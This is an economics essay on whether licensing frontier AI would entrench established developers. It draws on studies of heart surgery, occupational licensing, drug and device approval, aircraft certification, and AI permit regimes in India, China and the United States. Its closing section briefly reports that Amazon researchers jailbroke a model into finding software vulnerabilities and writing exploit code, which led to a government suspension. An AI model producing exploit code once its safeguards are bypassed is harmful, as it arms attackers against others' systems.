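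There is a serious economic argument for limiting entry. If a new heart surgery unit mostly takes patients from an old one, the new unit's owner gains revenue, but society pays for two units where one might have been enough. The same argument could apply to AI companies that each spend billions training similar models.

Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2009), in *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry*, studied how Pennsylvania's repeal of its law in December 1996 affected coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery. The number of hospitals offering the surgery rose from 43 in 1996 to 63 in 2003, as 23 hospitals started and three stopped. New York and New Jersey, which had kept their laws, saw less growth. Using them as a comparison, Cutler and colleagues attributed 10 to 16 of the new programmes to the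 repeal. The need test had therefore been keeping out programmes equal to 23 to 37 per cent of those already operating. Some of the new programmes opened in cities such as Johnstown and Altoona, where only one hospital had previously offered the surgery.

This is good evidence that a need test entrenches incumbents. The effect on the public was much smaller. The total number of operations did not rise, so the new programmes took their patients from the old ones, and each cost about $13 million to set up. But the new programmes shifted operations towards the best surgeons. Cutler and colleagues estimated that about 11 more patients a year survived as a result, and that the value of this benefit roughly equalled the cost of the new facilities.

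The Pennsylvania incumbents also survived. Their operating margins were negative for much of the late 1990s, but they were profitable again by 2002, and the study found no significant link between their margins and the amount of new competition. This matters because defenders of need tests often say that hospitals use profitable services to pay for the care of poorer patients, and the incumbents did treat more patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

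The Pennsylvania study's main weakness is that it lacks price data. More than half of the patients had Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, which sets its own rates, so new hospitals had little chance to make surgery cheaper. AI companies set their own prices, and a newcomer can undercut them. Keeping one out could therefore cost customers more than the Pennsylvania result suggests. The shift towards better surgeons also depended on surgeons being scarce. Their number grew by only about 5 per cent between 1994 and 2004, and new hospitals had to compete for people already working in the state. Leading AI researchers are scarce too, so new AI companies might move some of them to places that use them better, but would also spread them more thinly.

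### Professions and the safety of the public

Most licences for individual workers are closer to a safety test. Applicants train, pass an examination or do both, and the state does not normally limit how many can qualify. About one in five employed Americans between 16 and 64 holds an occupational licence.

Even without a limit on numbers, these licences can keep many people out. American states often license different occupations. Minnesota, for instance, licenses dental assistants, but neighbouring Wisconsin does not. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) used these differences to compare how many people worked in each occupation in each state, allowing for differences that affected a whole state or a whole occupation. Moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed reduced employment in it by 29 per cent, and raised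 wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent.

Kleiner and Soltas also estimated whether licensing's benefits exceeded its costs. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which offset about 80 per cent of the rise in prices. Higher wages made up for only about 60 per cent of what the required training cost workers. Licensing destroyed about 12 per cent of the total value that workers and customers gained from the occupation, and workers bore 70 per cent of the loss. Existing workers may escape this loss if the law exempts them from the new training. Kleiner and Soltas note that this fits the common observation that existing workers support licensing. An AI law that automatically approved models already on sale would give their developers a similar advantage.

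Kleiner and Soltas assume that whether a state licenses an occupation is unrelated to other influences on employment there. More important for AI, they leave out harm to third parties, such as a passer-by injured by careless construction work, though they accept that such risks could justify a licence. Their estimates also come only from occupations that some states license and others do not. When they extended their results to occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, licensing appeared to do more good than harm.

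Early laws on midwives provide direct evidence that a licence can save lives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 American states required midwives to hold one. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares the change in mothers' deaths after each law with the trend in states that had not changed their rules. Licensing reduced these deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. Midwives attended only about 40 per cent of births before the First World War, so deaths among their own patients would have fallen by roughly 18 per cent, provided that licensing did not change how many births they attended.

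States that licensed midwives might also have been improving hygiene in other ways. To check this, Anderson and colleagues looked at deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth. Better hygiene should have reduced these deaths too, but they found no matching fall. They also found similar results for city laws. Their evidence on safety is therefore fairly strong, although it comes from a time when women usually gave birth at home and a single attendant could make a large difference.

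Light licensing requirements for midwives brought much of the benefit. Mississippi required no examination or diploma, and officials there judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence. States with rules of this kind still had about 5 per cent fewer maternal deaths. The reduction seemed larger where midwives had to graduate from a recognised school, but that difference was too uncertain to rely on. If AI worked the same way, a few basic conditions might achieve much of what a costly approval process could. The comparison is limited because there is no known precaution against the misuse of an AI model as simple as hand-washing, which was widely known by then to save mothers' lives.

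The midwife laws are also a good example of Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. Doctors competed with midwives for patients and led the campaign against them. They blamed midwives for fatal infections, although studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had little political influence. The licences still saved lives, so a competitor's selfish support for a safety rule is a poor guide to whether the rule will work.

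It is less clear how many people the laws excluded. Census figures show no significant change in the number of professional midwives, but the census missed most of the untrained relatives and neighbours who helped at births, the people a licensing law was most likely to stop. A study of AI licensing that counted only established companies would likewise miss the hobbyists and university groups who might have built something if no licence had been required.

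Anderson and colleagues studied a trade that had no rules before licensing began, which was roughly the position of frontier AI in 2023. Research on stricter rules for occupations that already needed a licence has mostly found little or no improvement in health. In one study that Anderson and colleagues cite, Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than other recruits, though basic dental work appeared to cost more in those states. The first safety requirement may therefore do much more good than later additions, but each addition still raises the cost of entry.

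Licensing can increase the number of people in a trade if they would otherwise be banned from it. Kiser studied births in the United States from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent when states began to license midwives who were not nurses. Kiser found little evidence that this affected the health of mothers or babies. Similarly, if a legislature would otherwise ban the release of powerful open-weight models, licensing developers to release them might let in more developers.

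### Starting a company in 85 countries

Many governments also require permits that have little to do with a particular trade. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) counted the official steps that an ordinary small company in each of 85 countries had to complete before it could open in 1999. Canada required two steps and the Dominican Republic 21. The average was about ten steps, 47 working days, and fees equal to 47 per cent of average annual income per person.

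Djankov and colleagues found no sign that countries with more of these permits had better products or less harm, as they should have if the permits protected the public. Countries that required more steps had fewer companies with a recognised international quality certificate. Their water pollution and deaths from accidental poisoning were no lower, and their corruption was much higher. More democratic countries with tighter limits on their leaders required fewer steps, even after adjusting for income.

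The study supports the entrenchment objection less than it may seem to. Stigler's theory predicts that heavier entry rules will weaken competition. Business people surveyed did report less intense competition in countries that required more steps to start a business, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Djankov and colleagues controlled for national income. They thought the evidence better fitted a "tollbooth" theory, in which officials create permits so they can collect bribes and favours for granting them. Under that theory, the officials benefit, and established companies may suffer along with new ones.

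Applicants with money can sometimes pay to get approval faster. In Georgia, starting a company took 69 working days and $375 in fees, but a legal advisory firm could arrange everything in three days for $610. A large AI company would also find it easier than a start-up to pay for help that speeds up a decision, such as a good lawyer or a former official.

The comparison shows only that heavy regulation and bad outcomes occur together. Corruption may lead officials to require more permits, or poverty may cause both the heavy regulation and the bad outcomes. The study also excluded industry-specific permits, including environmental ones, so it did not test the kind of rule that governs a drug factory or would govern a frontier AI developer. It still suggests a risk in licensing AI, because the more freely officials can grant or withhold a licence, the more they can demand in return. A government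 might want political loyalty from an AI company rather than cash.

### Brokers and the shrinking membership of FINRA

American brokerage firms must join FINRA, the industry body on which Hassabis modelled his proposal, before they can deal in securities with the public. They have to meet its standards but do not have to show that investors need another broker. Theory suggests that the fixed costs of safety tests can drive out small companies, and FINRA's membership is a sensible place to look for evidence of this.

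The number of brokerage firms registered with FINRA fell by 29 per cent, from 4,455 at the end of 2011 to 3,184 at the end of 2025, according to FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026). More firms left than joined in every one of those years. Member firms' median time in business rose from 15.4 years in 2015 to 20.2 years in 2025.

Even so, between 96 and 172 new brokerage firms joined each year from 2011 to 2025, for a total of 1,813. The Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new trunk carriers in 40 years. The contrast is partly because starting a small brokerage costs much less than starting a major airline, but also because a new broker cannot be refused on the ground that existing brokers can serve the market.

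Small brokerages have long felt that the system is unfair to them. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) describes the complaint that FINRA picks on small firms in enforcement cases because they lack the resources and influence to fight back. Small firms also have reason to worry about fixed compliance costs, since nearly half of FINRA's members have ten or fewer registered brokers to share the cost of supervision, record-keeping and legal advice.

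If fixed costs were the main reason for the decline, the smallest firms should have disappeared fastest. FINRA's figures for recent years do not fit this very well.

| Registered brokers at the firm | Firms in 2021 | Firms in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 1,595 | 1,495 | −6.3% |
| 11 to 150 | 1,453 | 1,337 | −8.0% |
| 151 to 499 | 185 | 197 | +6.5% |
| 500 or more | 161 | 155 | −3.7% |
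| All firms | 3,394 | 3,184 | −6.2% |

The number of the smallest firms fell at almost the same rate as the whole membership, and slightly more slowly than the number of firms with 11 to 150 brokers. A firm that loses staff can drop into a smaller group, so the table may understate closures among the smallest. ThinkAdvisor's *Why the Number of BDs Could Drop 20% in 5 Years* (2025) reported that, over an overlapping five-year period, the number of large firms fell by about 10 per cent and the number of small firms by 6 per cent. There are so few large firms that a handful of mergers can change their figure considerably.

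Another explanation is that the business has changed. ThinkAdvisor describes a shift from brokers, who traditionally charge for each trade, to investment advisers, who usually charge a yearly fee. Firms that only give investment advice answer to federal or state regulators and do not belong to FINRA. Their number grew from 29,080 in 2016 to 32,263 in 2025, an increase of 11 per cent, while FINRA lost 17 per cent of its members. Advice-only firms may therefore have replaced many of the missing brokers. FINRA's rules may still be partly responsible, because avoiding them may be one reason to give advice instead of selling securities.

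Sokobin (2026), in *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*, lists regulatory costs among the likely causes of concentration, along with competition, large firms' advantage in paying for technology, and retiring owners' need for successors. Because he is FINRA's chief economist, his inclusion of regulation is some evidence that it contributed. But nobody can say how much each cause contributed, because there is no similar group of American brokers outside the system to compare with FINRA's members.

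### Which test a frontier licence would apply

Altman and Amodei proposed licensing frontier AI based on safety tests, and neither suggested asking whether the public needs another model. If a licensing authority considered only safety, the Civil Aeronautics Board's record would poorly predict its decisions. Better comparisons are midwifery, where licensing saved lives without measurably reducing the number of professionals, and the occupations that Kleiner and Soltas studied, where training requirements alone greatly reduced the number of workers.

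A safety test can still turn into a need test. Midwifery inspectors could check for clean hands, but experts disagree about how to measure the danger of an AI model. A regulator who cannot say whether a model is safe may ask whether its benefits justify the remaining risk. If three approved models already do the same work, a fourth brings little extra benefit, which gives the regulator a reason to refuse it that did not apply to the first three. But a fourth model with the same abilities may also add little extra danger, which would be a reason to approve it. The decision would depend largely on which comparison the law tells the regulator to make.

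A limit on total AI development would bring back the need test more directly. If governments capped the number of large training runs each year to slow progress, each permit granted would leave fewer for everyone else. Applicants would have to argue that they deserved a permit more than their rivals did, just as the four airlines that wanted to fly from Denver to Los Angeles had to. Established companies could point to their experience and existing customers. A limit on the capability or speed of each developer's own models would not create this contest, because approving one company would not affect the others' chances.

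The idea that competition makes AI more dangerous could have a similar effect. The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts that, in some cases, adding a developer raises the chance of disaster. A regulator that believed this could refuse a careful newcomer simply because several companies were already at the frontier. The regulator would call this a safety decision, but the newcomer would be shut out like an airline that applied to become a trunk carrier in 1960.

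## Evidence from drugs, medical devices and aircraft

The frontier AI proposals would have an authority examine each new model before release, whereas a midwife or a broker gets a licence once and then works under it for years. American authorities already examine medicines, some medical devices and aircraft before release, and Amodei based his proposal on the rules for aircraft. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. They note that most of the cost comes from the tests rather than the decision.

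### What stricter drug approval did

Since 1938, American companies have needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. At first they had to show only that it was safe, and they could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Congress tightened the law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. Companies then also had to prove that a drug worked, submit their plans before testing it on people, and wait for the FDA's decision even if it took longer than 60 days.

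The number of new drugs then fell from 233 in 1957–61 to 76 in 1967–71. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman used the demand for drugs before 1962 to predict how many new ones companies would have introduced without the 1962 amendments, and he attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments. He also found from expert ratings that few of the earlier drugs had been ineffective, so the amendments could not have worked mainly by removing useless ones.

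Peltzman's method attributes to regulation anything that demand does not explain, as Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas pointed out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. But researchers might also have been running out of easy discoveries, thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law said, and better science had made safety testing more expensive. To separate the effect of regulation from these other causes, the paper compared the United States with Britain, which began reviewing drugs for safety before sale in 1963 but did not require proof that they worked until 1971.

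Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a third of its earlier level in Britain and about a sixth in the United States. Grabowski and colleagues treated the British decline as the part that American regulation had not caused. On that assumption, the stricter rules multiplied the average cost of a new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. They meant this to be a low estimate, since British rules had tightened too and British companies also developed drugs for the American market. The British figures begin only in 1960, so they provide little evidence of trends before the change.

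### Which drug companies lost

Drug innovation also became more concentrated, according to figures from Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of new-drug sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

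The number of companies with a new drug fell from 51 to 23, but it would have fallen even if the law had hurt all companies equally, because there were only a third as many new drugs. The largest companies' share of new-drug sales is better evidence that the law hurt smaller companies more, because it nearly doubled while their share of the whole market stayed the same. But a few very successful drugs could have produced much of that change.

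Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, again used Britain as the comparison, but separated American companies by the size of their research budgets. FDA regulation severely reduced research productivity at the smaller companies. Productivity fell only moderately at the largest ones, which apparently more than made up for the loss with extra sales because they had less competition. Salop and Scheffman's theory allows for such a result. Thomas did not measure the injuries that stricter review may have prevented, so the result shows which companies gained, but not whether the law was a mistake.

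Risk probably explains part of the difference. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, but after 1962 fewer than one in ten did. If each drug has a one-in-ten chance and the outcomes are independent, a company testing 20 drugs has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 10 per cent for a company testing a single drug.

Large companies could also launch their drugs abroad. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the American discoveries that reached British patients went on sale in the United States first. By 1972–74, about two-thirds had reached Britain first or were still unavailable in America. Grabowski and Vernon note that a company with no foreign operations could license its drug to someone overseas, but would gain less that way. This advantage of large companies might matter less in AI, because a start-up can offer a model in another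 country without building a factory there.

Delay may also discourage companies from starting work on a drug. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (2019) examined drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and found that three extra months of review in a medical category were associated with one fewer drug in development. The comparison can't establish that the delay was the cause, since a difficult disease may both slow reviewers and deter companies.

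### A regulator that learns about companies

A regulator's decisions can add to large companies' advantage even if those companies have no influence over the regulator. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) built a mathematical model of a regulator that wants to protect its reputation and learns from evidence.

A company submits a drug whose danger the regulator does not know. The regulator starts with an estimate based on drugs in general, and s measures how uncertain that estimate is. Tests then reveal how much harm the drug does, but chance affects the results, and σ² measures how noisy they are. After testing for a time t, the regulator's remaining uncertainty is

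S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

Approving a drug satisfies patients who have been demanding a treatment. But if the drug harms people, the regulator takes the blame, and a recall does not repair the damage to the regulator's reputation. The regulator therefore keeps testing even after the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, because more evidence might reveal a danger before approval. The more uncertain the regulator is about a drug, the more valuable that evidence is, and the safer the drug has to look before the regulator approves it.

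Companies differ in how carefully they work, and the regulator learns about each company from its earlier applications. Suppose, for illustration, that s and σ² are both 1 and that t is in years. An unknown company's carefulness adds another 1 to the initial uncertainty, while a company that the regulator knows perfectly adds nothing. The familiar company's drug then needs six months of tests to reach an uncertainty of two-thirds, while the newcomer's needs a full year, even if the two drugs are equally safe.

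In Carpenter's model, a regulator's familiarity with a company can even outweigh a below-average safety record. Such a company can win approval faster than one with no record, provided that its record is not too far below average and the review is fairly short.

The model also predicts faster approval for the first drugs for a disease. It assumes that patients stop putting pressure on the regulator once a drug helps them. If 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug helps 60 per cent of them, 40,000 still need a treatment. A second drug that helps 60 per cent of those people would satisfy only 24,000, and one that helps 90 per cent would satisfy only 36,000. The regulator gains less from approving the later drug, so it takes longer to approve it, even if that drug is better. Large companies benefit if they can afford to enter new markets first.

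Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested these predictions on 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including unapproved drugs, which most earlier studies left out. Familiarity and early entry explained up to 70 per cent of large companies' advantage in approval times, and familiarity alone explained 30 to 55 per cent. Measures of political influence, including lobbying budgets, had no consistent effect. But lobbying budgets are a rough measure of influence, and they would not reflect an official's hope of a job in the industry.

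Critics of AI licensing therefore do not have to show that OpenAI or Anthropic could capture the regulator. Even an honest regulator might approve their models faster because it had seen more of them. This also weakens a common argument for capture, since faster approvals for large companies would not show that they had influenced the regulator. Stigler advised economists to infer a law's purpose from who benefits, but Carpenter argues that this inference is often unwarranted. Shielding an agency from lobbyists would not be enough to make it neutral between old and new companies, although lobbying could make the bias worse.

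Mary Olson found that large companies' advantage at the FDA had disappeared by the late 1990s. Carpenter and colleagues cite her work as a sign that better incentives for officials can reduce that advantage.

### Small companies that sell before approval

Despite these strict rules, small companies have become a major source of new drugs. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021), companies with annual revenue below $500 million accounted for more than 70 per cent of the nearly 3,000 drugs in the last stage of human trials. Companies with revenue below $100 million had developed about a third of the new drugs the FDA had approved since 2009.

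Many small drug companies do not take a drug from discovery to sale alone. As Carpenter and colleagues describe, one company may discover a drug, license it to a second for testing in return for payments at agreed stages, and leave a third to sell it. BioNTech, a German company that had never brought a product to market, developed its Covid-19 vaccine with Pfizer. The larger partner supplies money and experience with regulators, the advantages that the need for approval makes valuable.

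This is strong evidence that costly approval doesn't stop newcomers from inventing things, but weaker evidence against entrenchment, because many of these newcomers reach customers only by sharing their profits with an established company or being bought by one. Such deals might also work less well in AI. A biotechnology company can patent a molecule before showing it to Pfizer, but much of an AI start-up's value lies in unpatented know-how, and a large developer could hire the people who have it.

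### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, such as artificial heart valves, usually need clinical evidence and full approval. For most class II devices, such as infusion pumps, the maker need only show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, much as the maker of a generic drug can rely on evidence about the original. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale.

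Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device was at a disadvantage, the opposite of what Carpenter predicted for drugs. Its review took 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer than those of the companies that followed. Stern estimated that this delay cost at least 7 per cent of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. The novelty of the technology had little effect on review times, but reviews became shorter once the FDA had published clear guidelines. This suggests that reviewers were slow mainly because they had not yet decided what evidence to ask for.

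A pioneer therefore bore the delay while the regulator learned, and its competitors benefited. In AI, the leading companies would usually be the first to submit a model with new abilities, so this effect would help those catching up. But a start-up with an unusual design would also be a pioneer. Stern found that small companies were less likely to be first in a new device market, which is consistent with their finding the delay harder to fund.

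In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers compared types of medical device that the FDA moved into a lower regulatory class with types that it didn't move. After the change, more companies entered the market, and the number and quality of new technologies rose, especially among small and inexperienced companies. Medical procedures using these devices became cheaper. Rogers found no measurable increase in deaths or serious injuries from defective devices, and for some types the rate of harm fell.

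These findings are good evidence that review can keep out useful competitors, but they do not show that high-risk devices would be safe without it. The FDA chose which device types to move to lighter review, and presumably chose ones it already understood. Rogers attributes the fall in harm to companies taking more care because lighter review exposed them to more lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court had held that full federal approval blocks many claims under state law. An AI licence that protected its holder from lawsuits could likewise give the holder less reason to be careful. Lawsuits would be a poorer substitute for review in the case of a biological weapon attack, because the damage could exceed what a company could pay.

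### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

To get a new airliner certified, a manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply and how it will show that the design meets each one. It then carries out test flights, ground tests and calculations. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate for the design. The FAA approves production and individual aircraft separately.

*Certified Safe*, which recommends a similar process for AI, notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. It also predates the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67, although that accident did not result from a badly designed airliner.

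The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, Boeing put larger engines on a design first certified in 1967 and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. In both crashes, wrong readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly and the pilots could not recover. The House transportation committee concluded in its 2020 report that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that relying on delegation had weakened the agency's oversight.

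Certification gave Boeing an advantage with the 737 MAX but failed to protect passengers. Because the MAX was a version of an existing aircraft, Boeing needed only an amended certificate, whereas a newcomer would have had to certify a complete design. A newcomer would also have lacked Boeing's large staff of employees authorised to do certification work for the FAA. After the crashes, Congress tightened the FAA's control over such employees and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. An AI regulator with few experts would also be tempted to delegate work to the companies it regulates, and would find it easiest to trust those with the biggest safety teams.

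Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners because of the industry's economics, however, not because of certification. Developing an airliner costs billions of dollars, and each plane becomes cheaper to build as workers gain experience, so a manufacturer that sells few planes cannot match the leaders' costs. Airlines also save on training and spare parts by flying fewer types. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997, although both had certified aircraft.

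Bombardier, a Canadian company, got its C Series certified but had spent far more than planned, and Airbus took control of the programme in 2018. Boeing had brought a trade case against Bombardier, and the American government proposed import duties of nearly 300 per cent before a trade commission rejected the case. Small aircraft also need FAA certification but cost much less to develop, and the start-up Cirrus entered that market in the late 1990s and became a leading manufacturer. Small aircraft face lighter rules too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. But it fits Vipra and Korinek's view that high costs would limit the AI frontier to a few companies even without a licence.

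### Models that change every few months

The average time the FDA took to approve a new drug rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. A successful drug can still earn money for years after such a wait because a patent protects it. The AI model in the earlier worked example lost value at a rate of 60 per cent a year, so it would lose about 30 per cent of its value during a seven-month review and about 74 per cent during a 27-month review. Reviews as slow as those for drugs would therefore stop most developers, large or small, from releasing frontier models. The drug studies are useful evidence about who bears the cost of approval, but their figures can't be used to estimate how large that cost would be for AI.

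A drug also stays the same molecule, while developers and customers keep changing AI models. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training, or connecting a model to other software, can alter the risks, which makes it hard to say when a changed model needs a new approval. If every revision needed a full review, small developers would have to pay for one every few months. If revisions needed only a light check, companies with approved models could keep improving them while newcomers waited for their first approval, and regulators could miss a dangerous change, as they did with MCAS.

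American medical device law offers a partial solution. Since December 2022, it has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This suits predictable updates, such as retraining X-ray-reading software on more images. It would be less useful for a general-purpose model whose developer does not know what it will be able to do after the next round of training.

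The familiarity advantage probably carries over to AI best, since it depends on how a regulator learns, not on drug chemistry. A developer that submits several models a year would build a record quickly. But Carpenter's model assumes that a company's carefulness stays the same, while AI training methods change, so a regulator might soon learn little about a developer's latest models from its early ones.

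AI tests are also less reliable than drug tests. Toxicologists know how to look for liver damage and how often it occurs, but nobody has comparable figures for most of the harms people fear from frontier AI. A model may also behave better in a test than in use. In the invented example above, raising σ² from 1 to 4 would increase the extra testing the newcomer needs from six months to two years. Better tests would therefore reduce the leading companies' advantage and make the licence more effective.

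A regulator could approve models sooner and require further studies after release, but it would have to make sure companies completed them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of the follow-up studies that the FDA required for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments.

They also suggest that drug approval may work partly because few companies make each kind of drug, so the regulator can see who is developing what. If frontier models became cheap to train, many more developers could enter, and the licensing authority would find it harder to detect those that had not applied. That would give it another reason to keep the industry small.

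## AI permission regimes in India, China and the United States

Three governments have made AI developers ask permission before a release, or led them to believe they had to. India did this for two weeks in 2024, China has done it since 2023, and the United States began in June 2026 without passing a law. These regimes have far shorter records than the FDA or the Civil Aeronautics Board, but they concern AI itself.

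### India's two-week rule

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also had to label such models as possibly unreliable and report within 15 days on what they had done. A week earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had given an unflattering answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, had accused Google of breaking Indian law.

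The advisory did not define "unreliable" or set a deadline for the government's decision. Every language model makes mistakes, so a cautious developer had to assume that the advisory covered its model. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move by India. Pratik Desai, whose company made AI tools for Indian farmers, wrote that it had been foolish to think of bringing generative AI to Indian agriculture.

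Chandrasekhar answered on 4 March that only large platforms, not start-ups, would need permission. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer required permission but still required labels.

Two weeks was too short for the rule to change who competed in the Indian market. The reaction shows that small developers expected a permit to hurt them, which is weaker evidence of harm than an actual fall in their number. Start-ups won an exemption in three days, which fits Stigler's observation that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. The clarified rule would have applied mainly to Google and other large foreign companies, so it might have helped Indian newcomers during those two weeks. The government could easily drop the permit requirement because nobody yet held a permit worth defending and no agency existed to issue one.

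### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services open to the public in mainland China, while a company that only trains a model or uses it in-house needs no approval. The developer of a chatbot that could influence public opinion, which in practice means almost any chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This filing is in practice a deployment licence, because developers wait for the regulator to accept it before they open the service to everyone.

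A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, from calls to overthrow the state to discrimination and breach of copyright. The developer checks samples of its training data against the list and writes at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The developer sends its results to the regulator's provincial office, which can test the model itself before passing the file to the central office in Beijing. A company that builds a product on someone else's approved model usually needs only a lighter provincial registration.

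The first approvals came at the end of August 2023. They went to Baidu, China's largest search company, but also to the start-ups Baichuan, Zhipu and MiniMax. Baichuan had started only that April. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. Some are general chatbots, and many others serve a single field such as medicine, education or customer service. One company can file several services, so there are fewer developers than services. Very few of those developers work near the frontier.

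DeepSeek and Moonshot are the best evidence that newcomers can thrive under this system of approval before release. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, and Yang Zhilin co-founded Moonshot the same year. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes their open-weight models, along with Alibaba's, as uncomfortably close to the American frontier.

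Approval may still hinder newcomers despite these two examples. Both companies had enough money to pay for an assessment, and nobody can observe whether more start-ups would have competed in China without the filing rule. The regulator publishes the services it accepts, but not the ones it rejects or how long each developer waited, so the chance of approval and the length of the delay in the earlier entry condition are both unknown.

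The Chinese system also differs from the tests Amodei and Hassabis want, because it mainly checks what a chatbot says, especially about politics. A developer can meet most of that standard by filtering data and training the model to refuse. Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon requires scarcer experts and gives less certain results. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, so customers abroad can run the models whether or not the Chinese regulator approves the chatbot.

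The filing system may protect Chinese companies as a group. American chatbots such as ChatGPT are not on the approved list, although OpenAI and Anthropic also choose not to serve China. Chinese start-ups have had to compete at home with Baidu and Alibaba, but not with the leading American developers.

### The June order and the suspension of Fable 5

In the United States, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can volunteer to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access so that they can strengthen their defences. The order says that nothing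 in its section on this process authorises a mandatory licence.

According to Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At the earlier worked example's decay rate of 60 per cent a year, a model would lose about 14 per cent of its value in 90 days, 5 per cent in 30 and 2 per cent in 14. But the 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that.

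The clause on licensing was also narrow. It stopped officials from treating one section of the order as authority to create a licence, but did not limit their existing powers. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a US government letter that arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

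According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the government had never before used this export-control power on access to an AI model. The complaint gives one side's account, since Protect Democracy is a non-profit that later sued for the government's records, but Anthropic's statement agrees with it on the main events.

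The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Amazon is both a competitor of Anthropic and one of its largest investors. Whatever Amazon's motive, companies whose executives can reach the White House have an advantage when there is no formal procedure for raising such a concern.

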